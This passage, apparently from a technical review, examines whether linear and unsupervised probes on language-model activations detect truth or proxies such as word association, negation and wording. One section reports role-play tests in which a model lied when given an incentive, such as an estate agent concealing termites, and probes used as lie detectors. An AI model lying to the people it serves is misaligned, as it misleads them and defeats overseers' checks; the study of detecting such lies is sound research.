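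When the two features nearly coincide, a fitting method can in principle recover truth from the exceptions, but at $r = 1$ there are none. The variance is then $s^2$ along both directions, so the correction multiplies both weights by the same number and leaves the direction of $w$ unchanged. The weights are in the ratio $a : b$, and the probe ranks conflicting cases by the more strongly encoded feature. Differences in encoding strength between layers could explain why Jayabahu's ally-only probes followed the true bit at some layers and the prescribed answer at others.

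We can't easily tell which column of the table real activations resemble. Ying and colleagues report that in every dataset they tested, the best linear direction separated the two class averages by more than 20 within-class standard deviations. The two-feature model also gives about 20 with $s = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$. This match is only weakly encouraging because Ying and colleagues calculated the separation on the same data they used to find the direction, which can inflate it when activations have thousands of entries. A proxy could also produce much of the separation. With $s = 0.1$ and $r = 1$, the two-feature model gives about 45, and that probe gets every conflicting case wrong.

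### When the exceptions do not help

So far we have assumed that we know $\Sigma$ exactly, but in practice the experimenter must estimate it. For an activation with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains almost 8.4 million distinct numbers, while Marks and Tegmark's dataset of city locations has 1,496 statements. With fewer statements than entries, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the experimenter needs a workaround, such as adding a small constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting instructions, uses $\lambda = 10^{-6}$.

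In the two-feature model, adding $\lambda$ has the same effect on the weights as raising the noise variance from $s^2$ to $s^2 + \lambda$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than $b^2(1-r^2)$, the variation due to the exceptions has little effect on the weights, and the result is close to the plain difference in means. With $s = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$, setting $\lambda = 1$ would lower the AUROC on conflicting cases from 1.00 to 0.00.

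The sample also needs to contain some statements on which truth and the proxy disagree. If they agree on 99.5% of statements in general, a random sample of 100 has a 61% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case $r = 1$. A sample with only a few exceptions still gives only a rough estimate of the variance along $v$. When activations have more entries than there are statements, a probe can also fit those few exceptions through chance patterns in the noise and keep using the proxy for the rest.

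Logistic regression doesn't estimate $\Sigma$, but it can have a similar problem. If a linear probe can classify every training example correctly, logistic regression without regularisation gradually approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied a noise-free version of the two-feature model and found that this separator ignores the proxy if there are any training examples where the proxy doesn't match the label. They also found two reasons why real classifiers rely on proxies anyway.

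One reason a probe gives weight to a proxy is that real examples of a class don't all sit at the same point. Using images of handwritten digits, Nagarajan and colleagues found that separating more examples required larger weights. A maximum-margin classifier uses the smallest weights that separate the classes with the required margin. It can keep them smaller by classifying most examples with the proxy and using the genuine features mainly for the exceptions, where the proxy doesn't match the class. Nagarajan and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the proxy's weight. Suppose the proxy takes the values 1 and −1, the classifier must score every example at least 1 on the correct side, and separating the exceptions takes only 4% as much weight as separating the whole dataset. Then the proxy's weight is at least 0.6, so flipping the proxy changes a score by at least 1.2, which is enough to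 misclassify an example whose score was 1.

The other reason is that logistic regression approaches the maximum-margin separator very slowly. When the weights start at zero, every example influences the first step equally, so that step points along the difference in means. Later steps shrink the proxy's share, but only in proportion to $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, so the share reached after 1,000 steps takes until step 1,000,000 to halve. A higher correlation slows the decline further. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the majority examples in an image dataset until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The copies added no new points, but neural networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the proxy.

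A truth probe can therefore keep some of the weight it first placed on a proxy feature if the experimenter stops training early. Strong regularisation has a similar effect because it keeps the weights close to zero, where the fit resembles the first training step.

The correlation across the whole dataset can also be a poor guide to whether a probe gives a proxy weight. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a maximum-margin probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features already classify every example perfectly. The correlated feature only has to separate the examples closest to the boundary. Tilting the probe slightly towards it moves those examples further from the boundary, and the other examples are far enough away to stay outside the margin. For a truth probe, the closest examples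 would be statements whose truth the model encodes only weakly. If the proxy matches truth on those, the probe can give it weight even when it fails to match truth on many statements that the model encodes strongly.

These proofs concern idealised classifiers, but the problem appears common. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that concept directions taken from linear classifiers often achieve high accuracy while relying heavily on spurious correlations.

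### Features that overlap with truth without being correlated with it

Marks and Tegmark's objection to logistic regression, described earlier, concerns a feature that is unrelated to truth but whose direction isn't at right angles to the truth direction. Call this feature $G$, with direction $g$ and strength $c$, and let $k = u \cdot g$, so that

$$x = aTu + cGg + \varepsilon.$$

$G$ averages to zero among both true and false statements, so the difference in means is $2au$, exactly along the truth direction. Linear discriminant analysis gives a different direction, proportional to

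$$u - \frac{c^2k}{c^2+s^2}\,g.$$

The second term is the tilt away from $g$. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression gives the same direction on average when the activations in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance. Ying and colleagues found that the two methods gave nearly interchangeable directions on real activations.

The corrected direction can tilt far from the truth direction, by about 37 degrees when $a = 1$, $c = 2$, $k = 0.6$ and there is very little noise. It still classifies every statement correctly, because its score is about $0.64T$. A probe that points exactly along the truth direction has a score of $T + 1.2G$, so it misclassifies the half of the statements on which $T$ and $G$ have opposite signs.

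Marks and Tegmark use two versions of the difference-in-means probe. They use the corrected one to classify held-out statements from the training dataset, and the uncorrected one to classify statements from other datasets and to get the truth direction itself. In LLaMA-2-7B, the uncorrected probe did worse than logistic regression on other datasets, but in the larger models its directions usually had more effect on the models' answers.

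There is evidence for the same trade-off outside truth probing. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added a concept, such as a printed timestamp, to images and measured how an image network's activations changed, which gave them a known direction for comparison. Across all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on three datasets, the difference in means was closer to this direction than the weights of a linear classifier were, but the classifier weights separated the images better. Language model activations show signs of the tilt too. *How Language Models Choose Sides* fitted three kinds of probe to Llama-3.1-8B, and all of them separated the classes. The main remaining variation was partly aligned with the difference-in-means direction, but not with the directions from the corrected method or logistic regression.

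A better estimate of the truth direction isn't necessarily a better truth detector. The uncorrected probe in the example responds to $G$, so if $G$ becomes strongly anticorrelated with truth on new data, the probe's predictions can reverse even though its training set had no proxy. Klein's simulation shows this effect. With uncorrelated features, the probes became more sensitive to the second feature as its overlap with the target grew, while the standard probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.03. But correction cancels only features that vary in the training data. If every training sentence follows one template, the data contain little information about features that vary between templates.

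Difference-in-means also does not correct for a proxy that is correlated with truth. In the first two-feature model it gives $au + brv$, which moves further from the truth direction as $b$ or $r$ grows. Marks and Tegmark introduced the method for the case without confounding features, and relied on the choice of data to deal with correlated features.

### Features whose correlation with truth changes sign

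Marks and Tegmark noticed that the direction from false to true statements often differed between datasets. In LLaMA-13B, the direction for sentences such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan" was roughly perpendicular to the direction for their negations. The directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were almost opposite.

The first version of their paper offers three explanations. The model might have no truth feature, only features that sometimes correlate with truth. It might have separate truth features for different types of statement. Or it might have a general truth feature along with other features whose correlation with truth differs between datasets, which they call "misalignment from correlational inconsistency". The later version describes the same idea without using the name. In its description, one feature correlates with truth on both datasets, and another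 correlates positively with truth on one dataset and negatively on the other.

The two-feature model shows how this could produce the observed angles. Let $F$ be the "close association" feature. It agrees with truth on affirmative sentences about cities ($r = 1$) and disagrees with it on negated ones ($r = -1$). The directions for the two datasets are then $au + bv$ and $au - bv$, and the cosine of the angle between them is

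$$\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}.$$

The directions are nearly opposite if the association feature is much stronger than truth, at right angles if the two are equally strong, and nearly the same if truth is much stronger.

Marks and Tegmark observed this sequence across layers. In LLaMA-13B the city directions were opposite at layer 8 and perpendicular by layer 10. In LLaMA-2-13B they went from opposite to perpendicular and eventually aligned. Model size also seemed to matter, since the "larger" and "smaller" directions were opposite in LLaMA-2-13B but aligned in LLaMA-2-70B. A truth feature that grows stronger relative to the association feature would explain all of this. Separate truth features for affirmative and negated sentences would also explain the perpendicular directions, but would need a further assumption to explain the opposite ones.

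The sign-change account also predicts that training on statements together with their opposites should improve transfer, because it brings $r$ closer to zero. Transfer did improve, but some of the improvement has another possible explanation. When Marks and Tegmark added negated city sentences to the training data, most of the gain came on negated sentences about Spanish translations, which could also happen if the model had a separate truth feature for negated sentences. Adding "smaller than" sentences to "larger than" ones is a better test, since neither resembles most of the other datasets, and this also improved accuracy. In LLaMA-2-13B and 70B, probes trained only on these number comparisons classified more than 95% of the affirmative Spanish translations correctly, which a probe that read only the sizes of numbers couldn't have done. In the first version of the paper, Marks and Tegmark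 still say they are uncertain which explanation is right.

Even if the sign-change account is correct, pooling removes only proxies whose correlation with truth changes between the pooled datasets. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" are both true and both commonly believed, so adding negated sentences doesn't weaken the correlation between common belief and truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their statements cannot separate truth from common belief.

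## Negation, sentence form and wording as proxies

Negation is the easiest way to separate truth from word association. Adding "not" to "The city of Paris is in France" makes the sentence false but leaves both names in place. A probe that only detects whether the names belong together will therefore misclassify every negated sentence.

Levinstein and Herrmann ran this test in 2023 on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probe and trained it at three late layers, keeping the best of ten probes for each topic and layer. They added a seventh dataset of 10,000 sentences about capitals. Then they negated some of the scientific facts and some of the sentences about companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated sentences are true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

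| Tested on | Trained on | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other affirmative topics | 81.0% | 82.1% | 82.6% |
| Negated facts | Other affirmative topics | 37.3% | 37.3% | 40.8% |
| Negated facts | All affirmative topics, negated companies | 60.1% | 56.8% | 52.6% |
| Companies | Other affirmative topics | 74.2% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Negated companies | Other affirmative topics | 43.1% | 46.0% | 55.5% |
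| Negated companies | All affirmative topics, negated facts | 59.6% | 62.9% | 56.7% |

A probe that ignored the "not" would get a negated sentence right exactly when it got the original wrong, so its accuracy on negated facts would be about 18%. The probes' actual accuracy was 37% to 41%, between that figure and chance. Either the probes partly accounted for the negation, or the "not" shifted all the scores in the same direction, which would push accuracy towards 50% however badly the probes ranked the sentences.

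Training on negated sentences about companies raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%, even though the training data now included the affirmative version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes were probably detecting some feature other than truth that correlates with it on the training sets.

That conclusion seems right for the probes, but it doesn't show that the model lacked a better feature. The enlarged training set contained 550 negated sentences and about 16,000 affirmative ones, so "this would be true without the 'not'" still matched the label on about 97% of it. As explained in the previous section, a classifier can keep using a proxy for the majority and handle a few exceptions separately. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves expected that more negated examples would produce better probes.

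### Statements paired with their opposites

Marks and Tegmark used a more balanced design. They paired 1,496 sentences about cities with their negations, did the same for 354 Spanish translations, and matched 1,980 sentences of the form "x is larger than y" with 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". They then plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. This method doesn't use the labels, so if true and false statements separate in the plot, something that matches truth must be among the largest sources of variation.

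The direction separating true from false statements was often opposite or perpendicular to the direction for their opposites, but the two became more aligned in deeper layers and larger models. In the plots for LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for cities and their negations were opposite at layer 6, roughly perpendicular at layer 11 and aligned at layer 15. In the smallest model, LLaMA-2-7B, the number comparisons clustered instead by superficial features, such as whether they contained "eighty". Marks and Tegmark suggest that models build more abstract features as they get larger, and perhaps also from layer to layer.

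However, the plots don't always show weaker features. In the 13B model, the most visible separation for "larger" sentences was the reverse of the one for "smaller" sentences, yet probes trained on both kinds transferred well to Spanish translations. So the activations must have contained a feature common to the comparisons and the translations, even though it didn't dominate the plot.

### One general direction and one that reverses

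Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into an explicit model. They took six topics, such as cities, inventors and classes of animals, and wrote a negated version of each dataset. For each sentence, they recorded the activation at the final full stop in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, and they approximated it as

$$\hat{x} = \mu_i + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P.$$

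Here $\mu_i$ is the average activation for dataset $i$. The truth label $\tau$ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and the polarity $p$ is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The vectors $t_G$ and $t_P$ minimise the squared error of the approximation. Moving along $t_G$, the general direction, always leads from false to true. Moving along $t_P$ leads from false to true for affirmative sentences and from true to false for negated ones.

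The product $\tau p$ is 1 whenever the sentence would be true without a "not". So this is the two-feature model of the previous section, with $t_G$ as the truth feature and $t_P$ as the proxy. True and false sentences differ on average by $2(t_G + t_P)$ if they are affirmative ($p = 1$) and by $2(t_G - t_P)$ if they are negated ($p = -1$). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns the sum $t_G + t_P$, so it gives weight to both features.

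Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on five topics and tested them on the sixth. The general direction classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. The reversing direction did well on affirmative sentences but got nearly all negated ones wrong. The researchers found the same structure in LLaMA2-13B, Gemma-7B and the base version of LLaMA3-8B.

This doesn't yet show that the model has a general truth feature, because the decomposition always exists. Let $d_A$ be the difference in means for affirmative sentences and $d_N$ the one for negated sentences. With balanced data,

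$$t_G = \tfrac{1}{4}(d_A + d_N), \qquad t_P = \tfrac{1}{4}(d_A - d_N).$$

Suppose a model had one truth feature for affirmative sentences and an unrelated, equally strong one for negated sentences. Then $t_G$ would point halfway between them and would still classify both kinds of sentence correctly on new topics.

The number comparisons can distinguish these possibilities. "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" contains no "not", so if the model had a separate truth feature for affirmative sentences, true and false comparisons should differ along both $t_G$ and $t_P$. They differed only along $t_G$. A detector built on $t_G$, with no comparisons in its training data, classified 98% of "larger" sentences and 97% of "smaller" sentences correctly. Changing "larger" to "smaller" reverses the truth of a sentence but keeps the numbers the same, so a probe that relied only on an association between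 the two numbers could not classify both kinds of sentence correctly. This is probably the best evidence in the paper that $t_G$ is more than an average of two narrower features.

Bürger and colleagues averaged the activations of true and false sentences separately in each dataset, then looked for the main directions of variation among these averages. The top two captured just over 60% of the variation and lay close to $t_G$ and $t_P$ (cosines of 0.87 and 0.93). After they removed both directions from the activations, a probe could still separate true from false sentences about cities. The activations therefore contain other features that match truth within one topic, and each is another possible proxy. Balancing the topics in the training data reduces their influence.

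### Sentences with "and" and "or"

Bürger and colleagues also tested sentences that join two claims, such as the claim that Al Ain City is in the United Arab Emirates and Jilin is in China. Adding these sentences to the analysis did not produce a third major direction. A detector trained only on simple affirmative and negated sentences averaged 75.1% on the "and" and "or" sentences, compared with 70.2% for ordinary logistic regression.

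A probe could do well on these sentences by counting true claims, so they are easier than they look. A true "and" sentence contains two true claims, and a false one contains at most one. A true "or" sentence contains at least one, and a false one contains none. A probe that counted perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 on each set without distinguishing "and" from "or".

Using the same cut-off for both sets would reveal whether the detector only counts true claims, since a sentence with one true claim is false with "and" but true with "or". Given how Bürger and colleagues sampled the claims, a perfect counter that required two true claims would get every "and" sentence right but only about 51% of the "or" sentences, an average of 76%. One that required at least one true claim would average 79%. The detector's 75.1% is close to these figures. That may be a coincidence, since the detector also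 makes mistakes on single claims, but the result gives little reason to think that $t_G$ reflects the logic of the whole sentence.

The same problem affects a later test on Llama-3.1-8B. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on simple statements and found AUROCs above 0.5 on both "and" and "or" sentences for every topic. A probe that only counted the true claims in a sentence would also score above 0.5 on both.

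Sentence length also affects the score. The squared distance of an activation along $t_G$ was roughly inversely proportional to the number of tokens, so a cut-off that suits short sentences may be wrong for long ones. Bürger and colleagues compensated by multiplying the projection by the square root of the token count. They describe this correction as preliminary because they estimated it from one small, noisy dataset.

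Their full detector combines the scaled projection with a separate estimate of polarity. On new topics it was no better than logistic regression trained on the same balanced mixture (93.9% against 94.5%), which suggests that its performance there came mostly from balancing the data. But in 26 role-play scenarios where the model sometimes had a reason to lie, such as playing an estate agent selling a house with termites, it correctly classified 95% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression.

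The model lied mostly when it had an incentive to, so the incentive is a possible proxy for lying. Bürger and colleagues tested the detector on honest replies given despite an incentive to lie, and it classified 90% of them correctly. They had only six such replies, too few to establish whether the detector relies on the incentive.

### How the two directions change with depth

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Bürger and colleagues' main model. They trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on affirmative sentences. Their AUROC on negated sentences was about 0 in layers 4 to 10, then rose in the middle layers until probes trained the same way worked well on both affirmative and negated sentences.

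The relative strength of $t_G$ and $t_P$ explains this change. At layer 7, the reversing direction $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction $t_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%. By layer 16, $t_G$ accounted for more than $t_P$, whose share was shrinking.

We can check these figures against the two-feature model. If the two directions are at right angles and we treat the variance shares as the squared strengths $a^2$ and $b^2$, the cosine between the affirmative and negated truth directions at layer 7 is

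$$\frac{0.10 - 0.38}{0.10 + 0.38} \approx -0.58,$$

which is an angle of about 126 degrees. At layer 12 the cosine is 0 and the angle is 90 degrees. A difference-in-means probe trained on affirmative sentences should therefore reverse on negated ones at layer 7, be near chance at layer 12 and work later on. That broadly matches what Poulis and colleagues found with logistic regression, and the sequence resembles the one that Marks and Tegmark saw in LLaMA-2-13B.

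Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* captures a transition between early and late processing, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Bürger and colleagues' method for choosing a layer supports this, because it tends to favour a layer where both directions are strong. They picked the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class, and both directions contribute to that distance within a single dataset.

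Every sentence in the affirmative training set has the same polarity, so the early-layer probes trained on it must mostly read something other than polarity, such as whether the sentence would be true without the "not". Poulis and colleagues instead write that early probes "primarily capture sentence polarity" and that the model has not yet computed truth.

Two processes could produce that property. The model might only detect that "Paris" and "France" often appear together. Or it might retrieve Paris's location, find that the claim matches, and account for the negation several layers later. In that case the early feature would be an intermediate step in working out the truth, although it would be just as misleading in a lie detector. Negated sentences can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict a reversal. A sentence like "Aruba is a city in Oranjestad" could, because its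 names often appear together but the claim is false without any negation.

Something similar may happen during training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tend to appear alongside true ones, and false statements alongside false ones. The model memorised individual associations within a few steps. Much later, its activations began to separate true from false statements along a line, and this separation helped it predict the text that followed. Better prediction could explain why a model learns more than associations, but the order of learning in a one-layer model can't establish what happens from layer to layer in a large one.

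### Is the model or the probe at fault?

Bao and colleagues argue that the failures on negation come mainly from the language model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative sentences about each of six topics and tested them on the negations, in models ranging from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Topics above 0.5, out of six |
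|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

In the newer models the choice of probe made little difference, so Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. That fits the trend with size in Marks and Tegmark's plots. But an AUROC of 0.5 is a very low threshold for a detector, and they tested each model at only one layer, chosen by Bürger and colleagues' method. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong. The two-feature model predicts an AUROC of about 0.5 there, so small differences between topics could decide which topics pass. If one model's best-separated layer lay slightly later in the transition than another's, that model would look more consistent,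 even if both ended up with equally good truth representations.

Depth doesn't explain every failure, though. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did badly at layers 52 to 60 of LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model, long after one would expect the transition to be over. The model was older, and the probes were non-linear, read the last word instead of the full stop, and were trained on few or no negated sentences. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time on that model, so the late-layer failure remains unexplained.

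### Wording around the statement

Adding text around a statement can change the direction a probe finds, even if the statement itself stays the same. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts joined by "and", the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to those for the bare statements.

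Some of this change comes merely from adding text. Replacing the question with the meaningless phrase "Green table running bright" also changed the directions, though by less. Keeping the question but removing "Answer:" left the directions close to the originals. So the question alone doesn't cause the change, and a probe fitted on bare statements may not work on statements inside a conversation.

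### Rewording the statement itself

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested what happens when the statement becomes less like ordinary text. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements, along with answers to questions from three standard benchmarks, and altered them in five ways:

- They inserted between one and five typing errors.
- They added stray punctuation, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5.
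- They rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have").
- They translated them into French and Spanish by machine.
- They negated them.

Unlike the other studies in this section, theirs fitted a new probe to each altered dataset and tested it on held-out items from the same dataset. This tested whether the activations still separated true from false at all, rather than whether an old probe still worked. They fitted more than 2,000 probes across ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

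To measure how unfamiliar the text was, they used perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right),$$

where $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are the tokens of the statement and $P$ is the probability that the model gives each one after reading those before it. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. For a model with public training data, they confirmed that statements with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that data (a correlation of −0.69).

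On the original Azaria and Mitchell statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but AUROC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise this decline as the slope of a line relating AUROC to perplexity. The slope was −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear probe, and −0.64 when they asked the model whether each statement was correct and used the probabilities of its answers. These slopes are useful for comparison but don't show how many points the AUROC lost.

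The decline appeared in every dataset, and it was steepest on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. It was about as steep on questions the model had answered correctly in their original form. For non-linear probes, the largest Llama model had one of the steepest slopes (−1.53) and Gemma-3 4B had almost none (−0.07). But the larger Llama models' own answers tended to be slightly more robust, so these results don't establish that scale makes the problem worse.

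Translation was an exception to the pattern, because it hardly changed perplexity but reduced the AUROC more than the other alterations did. The unfamiliarity of the text, at least as measured by perplexity, therefore can't fully explain the drop in AUROC.

### Proxy or fragile knowledge?

Negation barely affected the AUROC of the newly fitted non-linear probes. Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the model's representation is robust to negation and that the trained probe caused the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found. Bao and colleagues conclude almost the opposite.

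The unchanged AUROC doesn't support that inference, because we would expect it from a pure proxy as well as from a robust truth representation. When every sentence in a dataset is negated, the association between the names still predicts truth perfectly, but with the sign reversed. A new probe can give the association feature a negative weight and score as well as before. To tell the two explanations apart, the experimenter has to mix affirmative and negated sentences in one test, or train a probe on one kind and test it on the other.

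The decline on misspelt and reordered text is more informative. If the activations had contained a truth feature that survived these changes, the new probes could have used it, so the decline suggests that the separation of true from false statements at the chosen layer depended on wording. It doesn't show that the original probe read a proxy, because typing errors could disrupt both the association between two names and the model's recall of the fact that connects them.

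"Fragile knowledge" reasonably describes part of the result. The model's own answers also got worse, so the problem is unlikely to lie only in how the probes were fitted. But a model can know a fact and still fail to recognise a misspelt name, and a few random edits to a short sentence can damage the word that determines whether it is true. Machine translation can also introduce mistakes.

Haller and colleagues also chose the best layer on the original text and kept it for the altered versions. If a model needs more layers to make sense of garbled text, truth might have become readable at a later layer than the one they probed. Poulis and colleagues' results make this a serious possibility, since performance on negated sentences went from completely reversed to good within a few layers.

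Fitting probes at every layer would address that problem. To check for a proxy too, the experimenter could run both the original probe and a newly fitted one on the altered text. If both did badly at every layer, the model had probably failed to recognise or recall the fact. If the new probe did well and the original did badly, the information would still be in the model's activations, and the original probe would have relied on something tied to the wording.

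## Probes trained without truth labels

People can label only statements they are able to judge, and they label some of those wrongly. Some researchers have therefore tried to train probes without labels, which would let them train on the questions they want answered, including those nobody can answer yet.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) introduced the best-known method for training a probe without truth labels, contrast-consistent search (CCS). A statement and its negation can't both be true, so CCS looks for a direction along which the two get opposite scores. Burns and colleagues argued that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to have this property.

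### How contrast-consistent search works

CCS starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question, the experimenter writes a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" ($x^+$) and "Are cats mammals? No" ($x^-$). One of the two is true, but the experimenter doesn't need to know which. The experimenter runs the model on both texts and records the activation of the last token in each, $\phi(x^+)$ and $\phi(x^-)$.

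These activations differ in whether the answer is right, but also in whether it is "Yes" or "No". To hide the second difference, the experimenter subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for the "No" texts:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-.$$

A linear probe turns each normalised activation into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

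$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by scoring everything 0.5, so the confidence loss also pushes the lower score in each pair towards 0. The trained probe outputs "Yes" if the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$ is above 0.5.

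Here are the losses for one pair under five possible sets of scores:

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency | Confidence | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | None |

The losses don't determine whether a high score means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe under both readings and kept the higher accuracy, so even a useless probe can't score below 50%. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that CCS still requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases. The experimenter can include questions with unknown answers, but a question like "Is France hexagonal?" is a poor choice because it has no clear yes-or-no answer.

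Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which covered tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. With one model excluded because it had trained on most of these datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, a prefix of wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the outputs, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, and the result may not show that CCS recovers what the model knows when its output is wrong.

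### Why consistency does not single out truth

The top two rows of the table have the same loss but opposite answers. Swapping the scores within any pair doesn't change the loss, so 100 pairs give $2^{100}$ patterns of answers with the same total loss, at most one of which is correct for every question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved this in a general form. Take any yes-or-no property $h$ of the questions, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe score $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. Then

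$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

and the probe's answer to each question is $h$. A second theorem starts from any probe, however imperfect, and constructs another with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers. (It uses a slightly corrected confidence loss that treats scores near 0 and 1 alike.)

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. A linear probe can easily express them on the training data, though, if activations have more entries than there are texts. With 600 pairs and 4,096 entries, it can normally fit any pattern that contains both answers. So a low training loss is very weak evidence that a probe has found truth, and what the probe learns depends on which solution the training procedure tends to reach.

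Levinstein and Herrmann make a related argument from probability theory. For any claim, the probabilities of the claim and its denial sum to 1. If the claim is "$x$ is true and $P$ holds", where $P$ is any property, then

$$\Pr(x \wedge P) + \Pr(\neg x \vee \neg P) = 1.$$

The same goes for "$x$ is true or $P$ holds". They conclude that coherence alone can't distinguish truth from properties such as "true and commonly believed".

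The conclusion is right, but the property "true and commonly believed" threatens CCS less than it seems to. CCS applies the same probe to a statement $x$ and its negation, and both can lack this property. If $x$ is true but hardly anyone believes it, neither $x$ nor its negation is both true and commonly believed, so a probe that read this property would score both near 0 and have a consistency loss of about 1. "Most people believe it" is a more serious rival to truth, because people who believe a statement usually reject its negation. A feature that represents somebody's beliefs can satisfy CCS about as well as truth does.

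### A probe that found the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann also ran CCS on LLaMA 30B, the model in which their supervised probes had failed on negation. For contrast pairs they used the same scientific facts and company sentences with their negations. The losses were very low, but accuracy ranged only from 50% to 57% across training runs. These are the results they report by layer:

| Layer | Total loss | Accuracy | Average score, affirmative | Average score, negated |
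|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |

About half of the affirmative sentences and half of the negated ones are true, so a truth probe would average roughly 0.5 on each group. At layers 56 and 60, the probes instead scored nearly every affirmative sentence close to 1 and nearly every negated one close to 0, so they were detecting the word "not". The loss at layer 52 was also far too low for a probe that scores every sentence near 0.5, so that probe must have separated the pairs by some other feature unrelated to truth.

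Normalisation should have prevented the result at layers 56 and 60. It gives the affirmative and negated activations the same average, so a linear probe's weighted sums also have the same average in both groups and can't all be positive in one and negative in the other. But these probes had a hidden layer of 100 units, which can use other differences between the groups. Levinstein and Herrmann got similar results with various settings, and they agree that a better normalisation probably exists. A better one would hide the "not", but it wouldn't remove the other consistent features.

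### Inserted words and opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds when the text contains a second feature unrelated to the right answer. They worked mainly with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and trained CCS from 50 random starting points in each experiment. They also ran two simpler methods on the differences between the two activations in each pair: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation, and k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters.

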